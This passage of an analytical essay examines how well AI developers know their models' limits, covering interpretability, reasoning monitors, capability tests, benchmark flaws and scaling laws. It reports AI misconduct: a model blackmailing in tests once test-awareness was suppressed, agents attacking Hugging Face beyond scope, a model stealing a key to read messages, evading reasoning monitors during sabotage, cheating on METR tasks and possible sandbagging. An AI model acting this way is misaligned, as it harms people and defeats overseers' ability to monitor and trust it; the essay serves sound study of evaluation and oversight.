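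A computer scientist who blogs as kripken answered them in June 2026 with the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a language model, researchers know the task (predicting text) and the parts (the arithmetic), but mostly don't know the procedures in between. Understanding a single unit doesn't reveal them, because a single unit can compute very little, while a large enough network can in principle compute anything a computer can. Training settles on some procedure from this enormous range.

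The two sides disagree partly about the word "understand", and Guest and her co-authors are right that nothing here needs to be magical. But the known-limits argument depends on procedures, as kripken's example of a chess program shows. If you learn that the program looks only three moves ahead, you know it will miss a threat that takes four moves to appear, even in positions nobody has ever played. A list of games won and lost would not establish that limit so firmly.

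Finding a network's procedures is difficult because they are often untidy. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. If so, a tester who checks one variation learns little about the others, which may be part of why chatbots' abilities are so uneven. Researchers have also found many separate groups of components that do exactly the same job, and when they switched off one part, other components sometimes took over its work. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a fact in one place, researchers can sometimes change the model's answers about that fact by editing a different place.

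### Looking inside a model

Research into these procedures is called interpretability. Axios reports that every leading AI company now has a team studying what happens inside its own models, and that Google DeepMind released its largest set of open interpretability tools in December. One of the most detailed results of 2026 came from Anthropic in July. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, introduced a way to read words that a model is using internally but hasn't written.

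At each layer of a network, the model's work so far takes the form of a long list of numbers, which can be called h. The method, the "Jacobian lens", turns h into a ranked list of words:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

J is a table that translates the numbers at this layer into the terms of the last layer. To build it, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in each number at this layer would affect the numbers at the last layer, for the current word and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 passages of text. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage, leaving what a pattern of numbers generally makes the model likely to say. W is the model's own table for turning the last layer's numbers into a score for every word. "Norm" adjusts the scale, and "softmax" converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.

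The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it correctly continued with 8. The word "spider" was in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. This alone wouldn't prove that the model had used the word, since a pattern can be present without affecting the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" at the same strength, changing nothing else, and the model answered 6.

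They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also considered whether the pattern for "ant" might simply contain the answer 6. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should have taken effect at the same depth in the network. On average, though, swapping the animals worked only at earlier layers, before the model had calculated the answer.

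Researchers have made progress in explaining outputs. For some answers, they can now identify an intermediate step and change the answer by changing that step. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method can work outside Anthropic's own systems.

The lens is still limited. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 192 swaps of this kind, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 had the intended result, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The patterns that the lens picks out never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the network's internal numbers. The lens can also identify only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and the researchers can't make sense of some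 of its lists.

Another experiment shows what the lens can miss. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was also using the language of the passage in some way that the swap didn't affect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that well-practised behaviour can bypass these patterns, and that bad behaviour might too if training had reinforced it enough. They recommend the lens as one tool for checking models but don't claim it would be sufficient.

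Even an incomplete tool can reveal something that ordinary testing can't. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes tried to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did, so it passed if judged only by its answers. However, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns connected with being in a test, the model threatened blackmail some of the time.

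The experiment gives a concrete reason to think that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on signs that the situation was staged. It doesn't measure how often the model would blackmail anyone in real life, because switching off patterns may disturb a model in other ways. Testers who had only counted the model's answers would have recorded a perfect result, and more trials of the same scenario would have made them more confident in it.

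### Written reasoning as a window

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks there is a much easier way to see what a chatbot is doing. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion, he wrote that users can "literally inspect the internal deliberations" of the leading chatbots by clicking on the "thinking…" indicator. He presents this as evidence that computers are easier to understand than ever.

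Kaplan is right that the written steps can be very informative. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during what was supposed to be a contained test. Without having to decode a network, investigators later read in one agent's reasoning that the attack was "outside intended scope" and that the agent should continue anyway because others were doing it.

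A model can also use the text it writes to work out an answer. Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest of the patterns that their lens detects and gave the model school mathematics problems. It did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, apparently because the written steps held results that it would otherwise have had to carry internally. On long problems, you can therefore learn a good deal about how the model reached its answer by reading its steps.

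A model can work things out without writing down the steps. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 immediately wrote only the answer, 49, while the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive depths in the network. When a model does write out its steps, they are also output, and training can change how closely they match the rest of what the model does.

Two months after Kaplan's essay, OpenAI reported in its safety overview for Astra that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Gizmodo quotes the system card as calling the change a "substantial decrease". It also notes that a 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,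 described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI cautioned that its findings came largely from tests in which people had told Astra to hide what it was doing. In its other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning, and took this to mean that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the arithmetic example, since a model can do short calculations without writing anything.

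How long the limit will hold depends on design choices. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped" layers, which process the same data repeatedly before the model produces a word, so more of the work can happen without text. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable.

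Kaplan's claim is therefore too strong even for the models on sale when he wrote it, and OpenAI's account of Astra is further evidence against it. Users can inspect a partial record, which is most useful for long problems and least dependable when there is a reason for the model to omit something.

### What understanding would add to testing

Knowing how a chatbot works would help most with cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to calculate doses. If researchers could show that the model uses one procedure for every drug and every age group, a few hundred well-chosen tests would be strong evidence of how it handles all the other cases. If they found that it used a different procedure for children, the hospital would know to test children separately. At present the hospital has to guess which differences matter. Trott notes that even when researchers think they have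 found the part of a network that does a job, they generally can't be certain they are right about its function.

Testing would still be necessary even if we understood how chatbots work. Engineers know how aircraft fly and still test every new design, because a correct explanation can leave out a faulty part or an unusual load. Someone who knew all of a chatbot's procedures would still have to measure how often they failed in practice. But they would have a better idea of where to look, and they could check whether the chatbot had behaved well in a test because of signs that it was being tested. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on finding flaws in its safety methods, wrote in September that checking models for bad behaviour was "starting to get really hard". He thought that new techniques, such as those based on interpretability, would be necessary to keep up.

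Testing alone can be enough when the use is narrow and stable. A firm that wants a chatbot to sort its invoices can fix the model version, test it on a random sample of its own invoices, have staff check some of the results each week, and test again before accepting an update. The firm will then know the chatbot's error rate about as well as it knows its clerks' error rate, without knowing how the network works. But it will have learned very little about what the same model could do with different tools and instructions, and the known-limits argument depends on knowing that.

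## How well the abilities of released models are known

The second premise of the known-limits argument is that developers know well how their models perform across the whole range of tasks people use them for. That is much more than a firm learns by testing a chatbot on its own invoices, because a developer sells the same model to millions of people for whatever they want to do with it. Developers do know a lot about their models' abilities. They publish long reports on how they tested each major model, outside organisations repeat some of the work, and researchers have begun to predict which untried tasks a model will manage.

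### What developers test before a release

A developer's main report on a new model is its system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, medical advice, factual errors and conduct in simulated offices. It also covers three abilities that could contribute to very serious harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement (doing the research that produces better AI). OpenAI has two thresholds for these abilities, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat, and a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

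To assess Astra against the High threshold in biology, OpenAI compared it with human experts on four sets of questions about practical laboratory work. Each question in the virology set has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks all the true ones and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1 per cent.

| Question set | Questions | Threshold, based on experts | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as successes |
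|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is there because Astra refuses some dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether it knew the answer. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success to get a cautious upper estimate. In the know-how set, Astra refused or sidestepped about 16 of the 60 questions. Its score is well below the threshold if those count as failures and well above it if they count as successes. OpenAI used the higher figure, concluded that Astra had passed three of the four sets, and treats the model as High. This is a sensible precaution, though OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change the conclusion.

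Astra did not reach the Critical threshold on any of four harder biology tests. Three of the tests use unpublished laboratory results, so the answers cannot have been in the training text. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help it set the pass marks for those three, and found the choice difficult. To test self-improvement, the company took 41 faults from its own research that had taken up hours or days of experienced staff's time. Astra scored 78 per cent, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the High threshold.

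To simulate coding work, OpenAI replayed its staff's old conversations up to the last step and had each model do that step. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one of Astra's flagged cases, someone had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. The replays were fairly realistic. When another model had to pick the original from two versions, it chose the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

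### What outsiders have checked

Some of these results hold up when other organisations run the tests. OpenAI reports in the card that a pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8 per cent when tested by SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the virology questions. SecureBio excludes questions the model refused to answer. Scored the same way, OpenAI's own result is about 60 per cent, and with 322 questions, chance alone could easily produce that difference. Irregular, a security company, set 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that Astra was much better at hacking.

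METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, has tested several OpenAI models. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates this by giving the model software tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model, in line with the trend set by earlier models. The range of uncertainty ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a factor of about five.

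Outside testers depend on the developer for access. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, had access to Astra for three days. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

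### Predicting success on a new task

A score of 70 per cent on a benchmark doesn't show whether a model will succeed at a particular task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a way of predicting this. It uses 18 scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds and natural science. A language model rates each task's demands from 0 to 5 on every scale, and the researchers use a chatbot's earlier successes and failures to estimate the level it can handle on each.

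Suppose a question about a contract requires level 4 in logical reasoning and level 2 in knowledge of society. A chatbot that can usually handle level 5 in reasoning and level 3 in knowledge will probably get it right, while one with those levels reversed will probably get it wrong, though the two may have the same average score on a benchmark. The paper claims high predictive power even for tasks and benchmarks not used to build the predictor. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same ratings to pick a few questions that can stand in for a whole benchmark, which makes testing cheaper.

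This work is some of the best support for the second premise, because it deals with tasks that nobody has yet given the model. If the predictor keeps working on newer models, a developer could predict where a chatbot is likely to fail, at least on tasks with clear right answers. But the predictor learns from recorded successes and failures, so it also learns from any mistakes in how they were marked.

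### Errors in the tests themselves

Marking errors are common, even in the best-known tests. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard measure of programming ability. A model gets a description of a real software fault, and hidden checks determine whether its repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs.

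At least 16 per cent of the full set of 500 problems was faulty. A model that solved every problem correctly, and had not been trained on the checks, might therefore score only about 84 per cent. A much higher score would be reason to suspect that the problems were in the model's training data, and OpenAI did find that leading models had been trained on some of them. OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and found faults in about 30 per cent of its tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems. Some of the failures recorded on the uncorrected tests were therefore due to mistakes in the tests rather than limits of the models' abilities.

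OpenAI reports similar trouble with several of its tests for Astra. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but OpenAI deliberately didn't tell the model this. Some interim versions worked it out from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". The finished Astra scored zero, against 7.6 per cent for Sol. Guessing at random, knowing there was one right answer, would score about 20 per cent, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it approached the question as much as its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is retiring the test.

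Astra also got full marks on a test of 41 known flaws in web software. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high, because in one case the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different one from its training. The company therefore built a second version from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on this version and found two previously unknown flaws, so memory doesn't explain most of its skill. Some mistakes are found only after release, and OpenAI revised Astra's scores on medical questions nineteen days after the launch because it had set up the test wrongly.

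Faulty checks and refusals make a model look weaker than it is, while memorised answers and leaked hints make it look stronger. A single score can contain both kinds of error. They don't reliably cancel out, and users can't tell from the score which is larger.

### Tasks longer than the tests

A sound test can also be too easy. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. Once a model completes nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate of the task length at which it succeeds half the time depends heavily on those five, and changing one result moves the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

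With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had a second difficulty. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy to get a better result. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
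|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

It is hard to choose how to score attempts in which a model cheated, because each rule assumes something doubtful. METR's usual rule counts them all as failures, though the model might have been able to do some of the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the upper end of the range is more than five years of full-time work.

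Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the general trend of progress and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, so the assessment was not fully independent of the developer.

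### Elicitation

Testers have to work to find out what a model can do. They try different instructions, give it tools, let it run for longer or train it further, and this work is called elicitation. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that its results are "a lower bound on potential capabilities". The reason is simple. If p(s) stands for a model's success rate with a particular setup s, then

highest p(s) among the setups tried ≤ highest p(s) among all possible setups.

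The left side of the inequality is what testers measure, and the right side is the model's capability. Testers can narrow the gap with more work, but nobody can tell from the score how wide it still is. Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, came from the same model in two setups. The inequality holds only if the successes are genuine, since a model that cheats or remembers the answers can score above its real ability.

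Test results also depend on how many attempts a model is allowed. Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking exercises, and it solved nine at least once. Its average success rate was 59 per cent, so a tester who allowed one attempt at each would expect about six successes. The nine matters more when considering an attacker who can keep trying, and the 59 per cent matters more to a company that wants a job done properly the first time.

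Time and computing power can make a bigger difference. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place). OpenAI's experts gave Astra up to 64 helper agents and had it attack a widely used browser without offering any ideas. It broke in after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it had broken into the official release. The two results don't contradict each other, because Irregular and OpenAI used different targets and setups. But someone who had seen only Irregular's result might well have wrongly concluded that Astra couldn't break into a fully hardened target.

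Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in the early days of chatbots that a model has to reach a million people before some of its abilities are discovered. Developers now test far more thoroughly, but some abilities are still discovered only after release. For example, a pair of settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI discovered this itself, without needing a million users, but only after other people had published a score suggesting that the model could barely play the games.

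Safeguards can hide abilities from users as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model. Fable, the one for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A customer who finds that Fable won't do something in those fields therefore learns very little about what the model can do. Developers can avoid this problem by testing versions without the training to refuse. OpenAI did so for Astra's Critical tests in biology, and the unrestricted version did slightly better on some and worse on one, scoring 0.35 against 0.40 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Removing refusals therefore doesn't guarantee a model's best performance.

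### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's statements about Astra's hacking ability show what a careful developer can claim, and when. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

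On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had met the Critical threshold, and that it would at first give only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI had full access to the model and a strong reason to look, but it still took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the ability to confirming it. During that time it could not truthfully have said whether Astra was Critical.

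Someone who accepts the second premise can fairly answer that the process worked, since OpenAI recognised the ability before it sold the model. This success counts against the idea that developers release their products blindly. But the known-limits argument depends on establishing what a model cannot do, which is harder than discovering something it can do. OpenAI had already dropped two of its older hacking tests because models had reached the top of the scale, so those tests could no longer show a limit.

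OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) raises the same problem in other fields. thezvi's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has made available outside the company that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly. thezvi worries that the model may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, in which case the lower scores wouldn't mean it is weaker, but he offers no evidence that it did either. He doubts that the model is Critical in biology but isn't very confident.

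### Ability and inclination

Even a complete list of what a model can do would leave out what it will do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking ability. A test of that kind shows whether an agent can break into the target it has been given. It doesn't show whether the agent will leave everyone else alone. After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this, with very hard or impossible assignments and a tempting target nearby that was off limits. OpenAI reports its results in the Astra card along with two other tests of whether a model respects a restriction:

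| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped | GPT-6 Astra overstepped |
|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| An off-limits target is within reach during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% |
| An access error or warning appears during office work | 64% | 19% |

The figures are for each model at its highest reasoning setting, without the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI gives 48 per cent for Sol on its launch page, in what appears to be the same test of the off-limits target, so even this number depends on how the test was run or the results were counted.

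Astra clearly does better than Sol on all three tests, but its own results range from 0 to 19 per cent, although the tests are meant to measure much the same tendency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a fourth test, which placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Taken alone, OpenAI's test with the off-limits target could suggest that Astra never does this, but OpenAI itself warns against that reading because the test involved only two planted services.

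Astra suspected that the exercise was simulated, and the Institute doesn't know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

A low rate of misconduct can be harder to interpret than a high one. Sol's misconduct was easy to see, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR wrote in June that it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. In September, Astra's rates of misconduct were far lower than Sol's, which could mean that it behaves better or that it hides its misconduct better. METR thinks outsiders can't tell these apart with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

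## How well developers can predict what the next model will do

The fourth premise of the known-limits argument is about chatbots nobody has trained yet, so even complete knowledge of today's chatbots would not settle it. Developers have good commercial reasons to predict what future chatbots will be like, since a large training run ties up many expensive processors for months. They are very good at predicting the pretraining loss, which is the average penalty for poor guesses at the next piece of text, but they have been much less successful at predicting abilities.

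### Scaling laws

When developers train larger and larger models by the same recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call the formula for this curve a scaling law, and a common version is

L = E + A × C^(−α).

L is the loss and C is the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "My favourite colour is". A sets how far above E the curve starts, and α sets how quickly the curve approaches E. Developers train a series of small models and find the values of E, A and α that best fit the results.

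Suppose, as an invented example, that E is 0.60, A is 0.40 and α is 0.05, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest run. The smallest model then has a loss of 1.000, a model with ten times the compute has a loss of 0.957, and one with a hundred times the compute has a loss of 0.918. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between the loss and E by about 11 per cent. From these three runs alone, a developer could calculate E, A and α and predict a loss of 0.852 for a run 10,000 times as large as the smallest. Real measurements are noisy, so developers use more than three runs.

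According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on a body of the company's own program code. It made the prediction shortly after training began, by fitting a curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI found abilities harder to predict. It predicted GPT-4's success rate on a selection of short programming problems fairly well, but extending the trend on another test in the same report would have given a wrong prediction. In that test, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

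Loss is easier to predict partly because it averages over an enormous number of guesses, and any one ability affects very few of them. Suppose a new ability helps with one in every 100,000 word fragments, and raises the probability given to the right fragment from 0.1 in earlier models to 0.9. The penalty for that fragment falls by about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.00002. Nobody would notice that change on a chart of the loss, even though users might find the ability extremely useful.

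A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* thinks the smooth loss curve is the average of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps, so the loss can fall steadily even if no single ability improves steadily. He complains that people who forecast AI progress from loss can't tell him the loss at which a model will gain any particular ability.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

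In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which small models failed almost completely at a task and larger ones succeeded. They called these emergent abilities, meaning abilities that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. For instance, GPT-3's scores on simple arithmetic stayed close to zero until the model had about 13 billion weights, then rose sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer takes 30 steps, all of which must be right, and a mistake in one step doesn't affect the others. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^30.

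| Accuracy per step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 74% |

The model halves its errors between the first two rows, but its score hardly changes. Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 takes the score from about 4 to 74 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores for whole answers would report that an ability had suddenly appeared. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was much smoother.

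Their objection explains a good many of the recorded jumps, and it suggests that developers can score individual steps in small models and use the results to forecast how larger models will do on whole tasks. But a jump that comes from the scoring rule can matter a great deal to users. A program with one wrong line in thirty may not run at all, so a rule that gives no partial credit is often the appropriate one. Small errors in the forecast for each step also become large errors over a whole task. If a developer expects an accuracy per step of 0.98 and the model reaches 0.99, the developer will forecast a 55 per cent success rate on a thirty-step task, and the actual rate will be 74 per cent. Real steps also affect each other, because a model can notice and repair its own mistakes, or build on them.

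Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring rule changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even with partial credit, models performed at chance on certain tasks until their pretraining loss fell below a particular value. Scoring with partial credit also helps developers predict performance only on tasks that someone has thought to test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, offer another explanation for some jumps. Developers increasingly use what they know about common tests to choose training material. This is different from training on the test questions themselves, and the researchers don't treat it as malpractice, but it makes some models look better than others for reasons that have little to do with size. To correct for this, they trained every model on the same relevant material before testing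 it. The apparent jumps gradually disappeared as the models got more of this training. A small model may therefore fail a test because it hasn't been trained on that kind of question, and a developer who wants a good forecast should give it some of that training first.

Studies disagree on how often scaling laws predict test results. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple predicted accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. A simple formula described the results on several popular tests well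 when they kept the ratio of training text to network size fixed. Their models had up to 17 billion weights, far fewer than GPT-3.

These results are compatible. A developer who keeps the training recipe constant and picks a test whose scores follow a regular trend can often predict the score. But developers of frontier chatbots change the recipe with nearly every model, and reinforcement learning after pretraining adds abilities that neither formula covers.

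### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Companies had kept such figures secret, and he acknowledged that the post would help OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI measures the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

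Pachocki calls the loss log-perplexity. The loss is easier to picture as a probability. If a model's loss is L, then e^(−L) is the probability it typically gave to the correct next fragment (strictly, the geometric mean of those probabilities). The middle column of the table shows this probability.

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct fragment | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
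| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | New abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities, which he can't name |

A rise in probability from 40 to 47 per cent seems small for the difference between GPT-4 and a system that can settle questions mathematicians have worked on for years. Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's response that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

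Pachocki says that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that he and his colleagues had long thought about began to arrive one after another in a Slack thread. They noticed the ability at once because they were testing and hoping for it. He expects models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 to have more abilities of similar importance, but he doesn't know what they will be and adds that "we may not be testing for them today".

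He proposes that developers agree on a loss they won't go below until they have reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. An industry standard would set the first limit and the conditions for passing it, and later limits would follow, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named neither a first limit nor a date. He also expects today's methods of checking models' behaviour to work less well as models get better at recognising tests.

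A limit on loss makes most sense if developers cannot foresee a model's abilities. If OpenAI could list what a model would do at a loss of 0.69, it could propose rules for those abilities instead. Pachocki wants to limit the loss because it is the one thing developers can track while the abilities are still unknown.

Mint's *Explained* quotes him admitting several weaknesses in the measure. Companies differ in the text they train and test on, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses improvements from outside pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which lets a model do much more without lowering its loss. Finally, nobody knows the value of E, the floor on loss in the scaling law.

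Because the floor, E, is unknown, it is hard to say how much progress there has been. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code would have removed about half of the avoidable loss if E were 0.60, but only a quarter if E were 0.30. Pachocki expects progress to seem to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a flattening curve would be poor evidence that abilities had stopped improving.

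Comparisons between companies are also difficult because their models can use different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into fragments for the model to predict. Suppose a model gives a line of code a total probability of 0.25. The average penalty per fragment is 0.69 if the line is cut into two fragments and 0.35 if it is cut into four, though the total probability is the same. Some observers worry that OpenAI changed its tokenizer partway through its series. Microsoft could make a fair comparison because it used the same tokenizer as OpenAI and got permission to use OpenAI's test text. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol.

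The curve itself contains the best evidence that loss is an incomplete guide to what a model can do. thezvi points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Chatbots improved enormously in that time, mostly through post-training and reasoning. GPT-5's total on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues was more than double GPT-4's. GPT-4.5, which many people found disappointing in 2025, also has a similar loss to GPT-5.5, a much more capable model.

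Loss is still of some use as a measure. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) remarks on how well it still tracks people's impressions of the models, even though it doesn't measure success at tasks. But loss, computing power and training methods have all improved over the same years, and thezvi doubts that anyone can tell from 13 models how much of the improvement in mathematics came from lower loss. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) makes the more limited claim that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and helped to establish scaling laws in 2020. He published Anthropic's own curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki's, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

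### The bend in early 2026

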